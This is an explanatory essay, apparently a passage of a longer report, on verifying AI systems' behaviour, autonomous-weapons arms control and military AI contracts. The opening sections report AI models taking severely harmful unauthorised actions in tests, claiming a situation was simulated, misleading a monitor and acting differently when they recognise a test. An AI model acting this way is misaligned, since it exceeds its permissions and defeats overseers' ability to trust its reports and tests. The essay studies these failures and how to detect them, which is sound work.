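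Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. In replays from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those stronger signs. Only a blunt statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and in 22% of the replays with that statement it still looked for a simulated place to upload the package. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and that the company's first report had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

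Anthropic had seen no sign of anything this severe in its audits before release. Those audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The company has since built one, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. This time it was fake, so the figures don't show how often the newer models would attack something real.

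Isolation would not have been enough in every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

The same mistake could happen in a control room. An engineer could accidentally connect the grid agent's simulator to the live switching gateway, and the agent would then open real breakers during what it had been told was an exercise. Separate signing keys would prevent this, because the gateway would reject any command signed with the test key. They wouldn't help if the live agent mistook a real emergency for a test because the readings were so unusual, as they might be when an ice storm brings down three lines at once.

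### Sampling real use

The most direct remedy is to judge the system by what it does in actual use. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

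Such evidence arrives only after the system can do harm. The power company could get some of it earlier by running a new agent in parallel with the old one for several months, on live readings, with its commands recorded but not carried out. The agent might still detect that the breakers never respond to its commands, so this works better for judging single commands than long sequences. After approval, inspectors can sample the live agent's commands, as they sample outputs to check for a swapped model.

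The drone provides less useful behaviour to sample, because its many peacetime flights involve no real targets. Software that can tell a practice range from a battlefield could behave well on the range for years and still behave differently in combat. The force can check every strike, but only after people have been killed.

### Tests that look like use

Testers can also build a test from real use by taking recorded conversations, removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. OpenAI tried this with roughly 100,000 public conversations and five of its models, graded the replies for 19 kinds of unwanted behaviour, and compared the rates with its best estimates from private use. Outsiders can repeat a test based on public conversations, but many of those conversations are old and people now use AI differently, so the test may miss failures that occur in current use.

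Replacing the last reply doesn't remove every clue. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages in each conversation, but the differences due to the original model's style remained about as large. A realistic test also won't stay useful for long if the developer can train the next model on it.

The grid agent is easier to test realistically than a chatbot, because much of its input is meter readings, which the regulator can replay from a real day. The replay stops being realistic once the agent gives a command that the real operators didn't give, since the recorded currents won't change in response. The regulator could restart the replay before each decision, or calculate how the grid would have reacted and accept some loss of realism.

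### Reading the model's internal activity

A verifier who can't trust a model's conduct in a test might look for the reasons behind that conduct. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but they can recognise a test without mentioning it there. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. Written reasoning can also mislead. Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation persuaded one of Anthropic's monitors that nothing was wrong.

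Interpretability researchers study the activations inside the model instead. One of Anthropic's tools translates activations into a paragraph in ordinary language, and another measures how closely they resemble the activity that usually comes before a given word. Anthropic used both on the incidents. The first tool's paragraphs sometimes contain invented details, and the second gives only scores for single words, so the company gave weight to a reading mainly when the two tools agreed. Even then, it said only that the results "weakly suggested" that Mythos 5's statements might not match its internal state.

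Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then said less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. A regulator could ask for the grid agent's test results with and without this suppression. A large difference would be a good reason to distrust the ordinary results, but a small one would be less informative because the suppression may have targeted the wrong signals.

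Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy interpretability tools, which inspect a model's internal activity, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. But when Anthropic studied the incidents, it trusted the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions more than its interpretability results. Another weakness for checking compliance is that the maker usually owns the tools, runs them on its own model and decides what to report. A regulator with the weights could run its own tools, though few regulators employ anyone who could interpret the results.

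The grid regulator avoids most of this difficulty because the monitor in the switching gateway works whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested. To check a promise that the drone will never attack civilians, the ministry has to combine test results, records of real strikes and whatever the supplier can show about the model's internal activity. None of these would reliably expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

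## Proving that a person decided to use force

A promise that an officer will approve every strike must be kept during a war, when no inspector is in the control room to check. Many people conclude that limits on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's involvement, cannot be verified. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, quotes a US government commission that called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The commission also recommended looking for ways to verify such arms control.

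### Why a ban looks impossible to check

The argument has four premises:

1. A drone that a pilot flies remotely may also be able to attack by itself.
2. The difference lies in the software, so both versions look the same from outside.
3. The owner can change the software quickly, even right after an inspection.
4. No state will let its rivals read the code of its weapons.

All four are largely true. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) points out that autonomy may be just one setting on a remotely operated weapon. Autonomy also needs no rare material or special factory that inspectors could watch, and hobbyists have built paintball turrets that fire by themselves. In *AI Verification*, the CSET report that proposed verification zones, Mittelsteadt (2021) adds that inspectors might not understand the code even if they could read it, because machine learning produces software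 that people can't easily follow.

But the premises only rule out a guarantee in advance that a given drone will never attack by itself. It may still be possible to find out afterwards whether a person ordered a particular attack.

A treaty could also avoid the problem by banning all armed drones, because inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and missile mounts. Altmann thinks it is too late for that, since about 40 countries already have armed drones and won't give them up soon.

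Gubrud and Altmann (2013) write in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has compliance measures. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to sustain without verification because these weapons may bring a large military advantage. Gubrud and Altmann see a significant risk that states would secretly prepare an autonomous mode for drones they had declared to be under human control.

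### A sealed record of each attack

Their answer is to check attacks after the fact. They wrote the proposal for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an organisation of experts. Under the treaty they have in mind, a person must decide on every single use of force, and an international treaty body examines the evidence later. It would work like this:

1. The control station records the video and data on the officer's screen, the officer's commands, and a camera view of the officer's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the officer and the responsible commander. These codes might be stored in physical keys, without which the weapon doesn't work.
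2. A "glass box" at the control station hashes this record and adds the time of the order to attack. The name means that anyone may examine the box's hardware and software. The hash and the time together form a use-of-force identifier.
3. A second glass box on the weapon detects the launch of a missile or the firing of a gun. It notes the time and hashes the weapon's own data.
4. Immediately after the attack, the control station sends its identifier over the radio link to the box on the weapon.
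5. The treaty body collects the contents of both boxes at regular inspections. The state keeps the full records.
6. Later, the treaty body asks for the records of certain attacks, hashes them, and compares the results with the hashes it already holds.

In the 2024 version, Altmann suggests choosing which attacks to check at random or in response to a suspicion, and waiting until the information no longer matters to the fighting. That could take months, but probably not much more than a year. Armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks, so he expects the extra cost to be negligible.

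The treaty body would have to guard its database well, because the identifiers in it contain times as well as hashes. An enemy who stole it could learn from the times how often a force attacks and at what hours. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief would find only gibberish, but that is true only of the hashes.

### One disputed strike

Suppose the drone destroys a truck on 12 May. The state that owns the truck claims that it carried farm workers and that the drone attacked it without orders. These are the events that the two recorders captured:

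| Time | Event | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | The software proposes the truck as a target | Control station's record |
| 14:02:31 | The officer selects the truck | Control station's record |
| 14:02:38 | The officer orders the launch | Control station's record, with its hash and the time in the glass box |
| 14:02:39 | The missile leaves the drone | Drone's record, with its hash and the time in the drone's glass box |
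| 14:02:40 | The control station's identifier reaches the drone | Drone's glass box |

In June, inspectors visit the base and collect the contents of both boxes. In November, the treaty body asks for the two full records and the state hands them over. Both match the hashes collected in June. The order came one second before the launch, and the drone's box contains the identifier from the control station. The one-second gap is only meaningful if the two clocks agree to within much less than a second, so the inspectors also have to test the clocks.

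The treaty body can now say that someone with the officer's key ordered the launch from a registered control station before the missile left, and that the drone was in radio contact around the time of the attack. This is good evidence against the claim that the drone acted without orders, but it doesn't show whether the truck carried farm workers.

The state can still hide a good deal:

- Until the June inspection, the seal depended on glass boxes in the state's own hands, and owners of hardware have ways of tampering with it. Sending each identifier to the treaty body within minutes would shorten this period.
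- The hash shows that nobody has altered the video since, but not that the camera pointed at the right truck.
- The record starts just before the officer selected the target. The software may have looked at thirty vehicles and shown the officer only this one.
- The force may have carried out other strikes with weapons that have no glass box.

Secrecy causes another difficulty because Gubrud and Altmann expect the state to disclose only selected details, and a single hash over the whole record can't confirm one part on its own. The designers would have to hash the commands, the images and the drone's data separately and combine the results in a hash tree. The state could then prove when the officer gave the order while withholding the images. But without the images, nobody can judge whether the officer had enough information to give it.

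Inspectors can check a random sample of recorded attacks, as they do with a model's outputs. If 50 of 1,000 recorded attacks lacked a genuine order, a random sample of 60 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. A state that cheats would rather leave such attacks out of the records, so inspectors should also count missiles and compare the total with the launches recorded in the glass boxes.

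The state might also refuse to hand over a record, and Altmann considers it unknown whether states will make their original records available.

### Inspecting the part that fires

Mittelsteadt instead tries to make inspection before an attack acceptable. Inspectors would open only the verification zone, which for the drone is the equipment that releases weapons. They would treat everything else as a "quarantine zone" and assume it contains AI. They would then trace where the release equipment gets its instructions. If an order to fire could come from a quarantine zone, the drone would fail the inspection.

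Navigation software still has to communicate with the weapon, so Mittelsteadt places a checkpoint between the zones, a short program that all instructions must pass through. It could accept target coordinates from an AI but block an order to fire from that AI. Like the monitor in the grid's switching gateway, the checkpoint can be simple enough for an inspector to understand completely.

This weakens the fourth premise, because the rival sees only a small part of the code, and the force can keep its secret technology out of that part. The main obstacle is that existing drones may be too interconnected to divide this way. Mittelsteadt expects states to introduce the zones gradually as they develop new systems.

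Inspectors who can't see any code could look for AI chips instead. If the release equipment has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably doesn't control it. But ordinary processors can also run AI, more slowly, and that may be enough for a small or cheap drone. Kallenborn would treat the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, which seems wiser for cheap drones.

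Two further measures can detect changes to the code after the inspection. The simpler one is for inspectors to hash the code in the verification zone and compare the hashes at later visits. The other is to fit a device that periodically hashes the code and broadcasts the result.

The other measure uses the weak electromagnetic signals that circuits give off as they process instructions. A sensor on the drone would learn the normal patterns of the approved software and report unfamiliar ones, without reading any code. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a similar method detected malware more than 99% of the time. Applying it to a drone is harder because ageing circuits, power lines and radar jamming can change the signals. Even one false alarm per 1,000 flying hours would mean two a day for a fleet of 500 drones that each fly four hours a day. Mittelsteadt calls the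 sensor theoretical, and hashing looks like the better choice for now.

Hardware attestation could connect these inspections with the record of an attack. When the drone starts, its security chip measures the release equipment's software and signs the measurement. The drone sends this to the control station, which includes it in the record before hashing. In the truck case, the treaty body could then also check that the drone flew with the software version its inspectors had examined, which can release a missile only on an officer's order. But the state owns the chip and could tamper with it.

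If a drone belongs to a network, a satisfactory inspection of that drone alone may not prove that a person decided to use force. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes networks in which one machine finds a target, another validates it and a third attacks, and these roles can change during the fight. An order from a trusted control station might then come from a program there rather than a person. Inspectors would have to trace the order back to a person, checking every machine that can issue such orders.

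### When the radio link fails

A jammed link is a problem for the record-keeping scheme because the control station's identifier can't reach the drone. Gubrud and Altmann's rule for this case is that an operator who lacks positive control over the selection of the target and the attack must refuse to use the weapon. Under that rule, a launch with no identifier on the drone is a possible violation.

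Armed forces may find this unacceptable, since an enemy could stop their attacks by jamming. A less strict rule would let an officer approve a particular target before contact is lost, for a limited time and area. The drone would carry the signed approval, and its glass box would record the time of the last contact. Inspectors could later confirm that the drone attacked within those limits, but not that the officer would still have approved the attack if, for example, a bus had stopped beside the target after contact was lost.

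A dishonest state could also blame jamming for missing identifiers. Inspectors could check whether other drones in the area kept their radio links at the time. If they did, the excuse is weak.

Drones that destroy themselves when they attack are the worst case, because the record on board is lost. Altmann proposes that just before the attack they send their data to the control station, where a glass box stores both hashes. If the enemy jams the link, the data never arrives and the explosion destroys the only copy. Altmann lists the rules for such weapons among the questions that need more research. This gap is large because Ukraine and Russia have each built more than a million drones and expect to lose most of them.

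### One approval for twelve missiles

If an officer approves attacks on any air-defence radar in a valley for the next 40 minutes, and a group of drones then launches twelve missiles, the records will show one order and twelve launches. Gubrud and Altmann want a human decision for each use of force, and by that standard eleven of the launches would be violations. The military could reply that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also allows an operator to select a specific group of targets. The two sides could agree on every entry in the record and still disagree about whether the military had kept its promise.

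The treaty therefore has to say what one approval may cover. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), treats drones like these as autonomous even though a person set the target parameters. It says that states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that the weapons can carry out autonomously, but it doesn't ban the weapons for being autonomous.

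Limits of this kind are easy to verify if they contain figures. An inspector can compare "at most four launches in 40 minutes" with the entries in a glass box. The draft leaves the figures to each state, which may choose a limit so high that no operation would reach it.

### What counts as human control

Even when each order covers a single missile, approval may be a formality. An officer who approves 240 targets in two hours has 30 seconds on average for each, including the time to look at the image. The record would still contain 240 valid orders, each with video of a hand pressing the button.

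Pakistan's delegation to the UN talks proposed a useful distinction in 2025, according to 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine. Human judgement means deciding whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the force has taken feasible precautions. Human control means being able to act on that judgement by starting, changing or stopping the attack. A record gives much better evidence of control than of judgement:

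| Requirement | What a record can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A particular officer gave the order | Whose key the console used, and hands on the controls | Whether the key's owner was sitting there |
| The officer had enough information | What was on the screen | Whether it was accurate and complete |
| The officer had enough time | How long the target was on the screen before the order | Whether the officer used the time to examine it |
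| The officer could refuse or stop the attack | Earlier refusals, and a stop command that works | Whether superiors punish officers who refuse |
| The officer judged the attack lawful | A spoken or written reason, if the rules require one | Whether the officer believed it |

A short decision time can be misleading. An officer who approves a strike in four seconds may have watched the same building for an hour. A recording that begins just before the selection would omit that hour, so the state would have a good reason to keep the earlier video too. In defence against an incoming missile, there may be less than four seconds to decide. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt such strictly defensive systems, as long as a person supervises them and they never attack people.

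Patterns over many decisions are more informative than any single decision. If an officer has approved 2,000 proposals in a row, either the software is extremely good or the officer isn't checking. A force could test which is true by mixing known mistakes into the proposals during an exercise, for example 20 ambulances among 200 vehicles. An officer who approves all 20 isn't checking. But officers usually know when they are in an exercise and may take more care than they would on the tenth night of a war.

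Gubrud and Altmann set a much higher standard for information. The commander must be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, target recognition or processing of raw data. The drone in this example would fail this standard, because its software finds and ranks the vehicles before the officer sees them. Many remotely operated weapons might fail too, since modern cameras and sensors process nearly everything they record. A more practical rule would let the software make suggestions, as long as the officer also sees the unprocessed image and has time to study it.

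### A weapon that nobody declared

None of these records exist for a weapon that the state keeps secret. Kallenborn therefore looks for evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's cooperation:

- Drones that react much faster than a person could may be acting by themselves, if somebody else's sensors recorded the reaction.
- Hundreds of drones that adapt to events at the same time probably don't have a pilot each. Drones that only follow a programmed route are weaker evidence, because this kind of autonomy hardly worries arms controllers.
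- A captured drone may contain flight logs, images and software. If it has no means of receiving commands, it very probably operated autonomously.

The last kind of evidence is the best, but it may be hardest to get from the drones most worth examining, because military drones can have encryption and self-destruct functions. If investigators find an autonomous mode, they still have to show that the force used it in the attack in question. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones were technically capable of it.

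Gubrud and Altmann argue that a militarily powerful autonomous system, even a secret one, would need extensive trials, which would be difficult to conceal. Altmann also proposes inspections of bases, observers at military exercises and information from witnesses. The argument is fairly convincing for a swarm meant to attack warships, but much less so for a small drone with a new program, which a few engineers could test in a barn.

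### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, their group of experts adopted a report with elements for a future agreement. According to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries support the text.

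The report defines the weapons by what they are "capable of" doing without a person operating them. Read literally, the definition includes a drone with an autonomous mode that its crew never uses. It therefore depends on capability, the property that inspectors find hardest to see.

The drafts contain very little about verification. The December 2025 version includes no inspections, no outside verifier and no duty to record attacks. Under it, states are to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may have broken the law of war, so a state under suspicion would investigate itself.

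By July 2026 a new draft also required the weapons to be traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep this requirement. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The limit on targets would help inspectors a little, because identifying a tank depends less on the circumstances than determining whether a bus is carrying soldiers. Neither proposal included any outside checks.

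한겨레21 reports that Russia, India and Israel objected at the September meeting that terms such as traceability were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham proposed defining traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. Italy defended traceability and explainability as important safeguards against unintended attacks. The final report omits both words, the limit on the number of autonomous attacks, and the duty to review changes to the software that selects targets.

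Human control is in dispute too. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said the text should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, the officer who approved twelve missiles at once may have exercised enough control.

The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with the report. They couldn't agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

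Researchers can test the record-keeping scheme before there is a treaty. Altmann says they can try out the glass boxes and the transfer of hashes in simulations, and that they still need to study systematically how a state might cheat. States could also use sealed records before a treaty to build confidence, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. The ministry in the drone example could deposit its identifiers with a neutral country and invite an ally to choose ten strikes a year for examination. The ministry could also learn from these inspections if its officers were approving targets every few seconds, which it needs to know anyway.

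## Promises and checks in military contracts and rules

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so most limits on military AI are in contracts and the armed forces' own rules. In 2026 the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI tried to keep the Pentagon from using their language models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic relied on its contract, while OpenAI signed a contract but also kept technical control of its service, which it said would let it check how the Pentagon used the models.

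In such a deal, the supplier wants evidence of how the military uses the model, so the military is the prover. The military also wants evidence that the supplier hasn't tampered with the model, and for that claim the supplier is the prover. If the supplier can watch and block requests, it gets better evidence about the military, but the military has more reason to worry about the supplier.

### Limits that Anthropic could not check

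US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon began using a special version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. A year later, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from defence work, and Anthropic sued. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a trial court decision from August, describes how the arrangement had worked, mostly from undisputed facts.

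The commercial version of Claude has software that looks for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had a weaker version, which recorded a risk score for each prompt but couldn't block anything. Anthropic had no access to the scores or to the prompts.

Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

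If the Pentagon had used Claude to pick targets for an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a journalist or a contractor who disclosed it. The risk scores could have helped an inspector with a security clearance detect such use. A high score doesn't prove a violation, but the inspector could have read the fifty highest-scoring prompts each month and asked what they were for. The contract would have needed a clause giving someone outside the chain of command the right to see those prompts.

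In practice, Anthropic could do little more than ask how Claude was used. One of its executives questioned a defence software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the vendor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, citing media reports in the court record. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, still gave the executive's question as one reason to treat Anthropic as a security risk.

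Michael also objected to an offer he said Anthropic had made in December 2025, under which the Pentagon could call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. He called this a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any say in operations beyond its usage policy. But Michael's objection to the phone call was reasonable, because an officer facing an incoming missile can't wait for a company to approve an exception.

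### What OpenAI kept under its own control

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon announced that it would exclude Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: its technology must not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The company relies on four safeguards:

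- The models run only in the cloud, never on edge devices, which are computers in the field such as the one on board a drone.
- OpenAI runs its own safety software around the models. This includes classifiers, programs that label requests or answers as acceptable or suspicious, which OpenAI can update.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the Pentagon, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop".
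- The contract limits what the Pentagon may do, and OpenAI can terminate it after a violation.

OpenAI said that other AI companies had weakened their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. This fairly describes what the California court later found about Claude Gov. OpenAI also argued that the American military needs strong models because its potential adversaries are adopting AI. It hoped to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies, asked the government to offer them all the same terms, and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

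Its boldest claim is that its way of deploying the models "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. He was a competitor writing on the day his company lost the Pentagon's business, and the phrase states a judgment without supporting it, so the claim needs to be checked on its merits.

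The contract prohibits less than OpenAI's red lines do. The red line on autonomous weapons forbids using OpenAI's models to direct them. The contract forbids this only when the model directs them independently and "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon approved a swarm of drones that were allowed to attack without a person's decision, and an OpenAI model assigned their targets, that would cross the red line. It wouldn't breach the contract if no rule required human control in that case.

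It is also unclear whether the limits would hold if the rules changed. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood when it was signed, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. But the published passage gives a date for only one Pentagon policy, which it cites for its testing requirements, and gives no date for the rules that require human control. The full contract may settle this, but OpenAI published only the parts it considered relevant.

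On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on surveillance and left the weapons clause unchanged. The model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the limit covers personal data that the government buys from companies. The word "intentionally" makes the promise hard to check, because a log can record that an analyst looked up 10,000 Americans but not why. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. OpenAI can check this much more easily because it can see which organisations have accounts, but an authorised user could still pass answers to an agency without one.

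### Does an autonomous weapon need a model on board?

OpenAI argues that a model that stays in the cloud can't power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon needs its model on board. This need is real for a weapon that has to choose targets after losing its radio link, which is likely to happen against an enemy who jams communications.

But a weapon can also receive its target over the radio. A surveillance drone could send images to a model in a data centre, which picks out a parked radar vehicle and returns its position. A program then passes the position to an armed drone, which flies there and attacks. No person has approved the target, and the armed drone carries nothing more advanced than navigation software. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the September appeals ruling on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, describes a use of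 Claude in which it "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target" and launches a strike. This description does not require the model to be inside the weapon.

Delay matters more if the target moves. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 50 metres in the three seconds it might take to send the image, run the model and return the answer. A small tracking program on the drone could correct for this by following the vehicle that the cloud model picked out. The drone would then need some AI on board, but it wouldn't have to come from OpenAI.

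Keeping the models in the cloud therefore makes some autonomous weapons impractical but doesn't rule them out. It also helps verification, because the weights stay on known machines and every request passes through software that OpenAI runs. OpenAI would not see any requests made to a copy of the model on a drone.

### What a classifier can learn from a request

OpenAI's claim also assumes that its classifiers can recognise a forbidden use. Suppose a user submits an image with the question "Which of these 40 vehicles is most likely to be a missile launcher?" An analyst might ask this for a report, an officer might ask it before deciding on a strike, or a program might ask it and send the answer straight to a weapon. The text is the same in all three cases, and the violation happens after the answer leaves OpenAI's system.

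Requests that arrive every two seconds all night and ask for coordinates in a format only a computer would read probably come from a program. A classifier could flag this pattern, but a careful user could slow the requests down or split the task into questions that each look harmless. Many legitimate military programs also send automatic requests, for example to sort reports.

Even a good classifier will produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose the Pentagon sends 100,000 requests a day, of which ten break the rules. If the classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it raises about 109 alarms, of which only nine are real violations. Somebody has to investigate them all. OpenAI can detect a possible violation on its own, but to confirm it, OpenAI would usually have to ask the Pentagon what happened to the answer.

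The cleared engineers may help with this, since they can ask officers about a suspicious request and may notice things that classifiers miss. OpenAI hasn't published how many there are, which operations they can see, or whether they can stop one. Being "in the loop" doesn't mean they approve strikes. If they found a violation, secrecy rules would probably prevent them from telling the public.

A better place for the check is the connection between the cloud and the weapon network. The network could reject coordinates from the cloud unless an officer had signed an approval for that target. OpenAI would then need a sealed record from the military's side of the connection, like those arms controllers have proposed for treaties, but the published terms don't give it one.

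### Who outside can confirm it

OpenAI uses "independently" to mean independently of the Pentagon, but it is still a paid supplier with a commercial interest in reporting no problems. The public can read some extracts from the contract and OpenAI's account of the rest, which is roughly what a company provides when it audits itself.

Several American institutions, including the congressional committees that oversee the armed forces and the Pentagon's inspector general, could check compliance better without publishing any secrets. They would need the full contract, evidence that the approved classifiers examined every request, the number of requests and alarms, and the outcome of each alarm. An inspector could then trace a sample of alarms through the military's own records. A sample of requests that raised no alarm would be just as important, since otherwise the inspector would see only the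 cases that the classifiers had caught.

OpenAI's stated remedy for a violation is to terminate the agreement, but it can do so only if it finds out about the violation, and termination would come too late for the victim of an unlawful strike. Terminating could also harm OpenAI. Before the company published its agreement, the Pentagon had announced that it would exclude a supplier that insisted on its own limits. A company that cut off service during a conflict could expect at least as harsh a response.

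### How the Pentagon can check its supplier

Michael set out the Pentagon's fears about Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could drift as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. These are reasonable worries about any model that a military relies on, and different checks apply to each:

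| Worry | What the Pentagon can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier alters or disables the model during an operation | The hash of the weights, through attestation, and the connections to the machine | Anything that the supplier runs itself |
| The model drifts | The same hash | Whether the model still suits new conditions |
| The model contains a hidden trigger | Tests, and scans of the weights | Triggers that neither the tests nor the scans find |
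| The next version refuses tasks that this one performs | Both versions' answers to the same tasks | Tasks that nobody included |

Claude Gov did well on the first two. The Northern District of California found that a deployed model is static and that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down. Anthropic supplied evidence for this, and the government offered none against it. Updating Claude means training a new model and completely replacing the old one. Before each replacement, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test the new version. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

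The court also noted that the Pentagon had not explained in its record why its own tests would fail to find drift or hidden biases. The government could have argued that tests may miss a trigger hidden in a model. That argument is strong but applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In the government's view, Anthropic differed from other suppliers in that the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

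Comparing versions is fairly simple. Suppose the Pentagon keeps a secret set of 2,000 typical tasks, and the current model refuses ten of them. If the new version refuses 40, the difference is too large to be chance, and the Pentagon can reject the new version, keep the old one, and ask the supplier to explain. Claude had in fact refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the commercial version. The court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem.

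OpenAI's arrangement is harder to secure in this way. The weights in the cloud may stay the same for months, but OpenAI can update its classifiers, and an update could block requests that were allowed the day before. This gives OpenAI more technical power over a running operation than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. The Pentagon could demand to test every update first, which would protect it from surprises but delay fixes for newly discovered misuse. A sensible compromise would let OpenAI immediately install new classifiers that only raise alarms, but require the Pentagon's approval for any that block requests.

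### Why two courts reached different results

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two separate laws, and different courts reviewed the two decisions. The law before the California court covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August the judge ruled that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "we are very close here". The court found this hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat. It added that the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

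The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt it or deny its use. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under this law by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote in the opinion (No. 26-1049) that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that Claude posed a risk covered by the statute. His first reason was that "the company encodes restrictions into Claude that prevent the model from performing tasks". He added that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had then left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

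According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote switch to disable the model. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. The majority also held that the law doesn't require a bad motive.

The majority is right that a model can't stay fixed for long. AI improves so quickly that a force using last year's model would soon be at a disadvantage, and old software needs security fixes. The supplier therefore has lasting influence, which hashing the current weights can't remove. But it can't use that influence to change a model during an operation, because the old version keeps running until the Pentagon has tested the new one and chosen to install it. The majority's reasoning would also apply to OpenAI or any other company that trains its models to refuse certain requests.

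Bot Mutiny reports that the majority also allowed the Secretary to make a clean break instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor. Such an examination would have been slow and expensive. A more limited check of the model's hash, connections and refusals would have answered most of Michael's technical questions, but not whether Anthropic would keep supplying new versions on acceptable terms.

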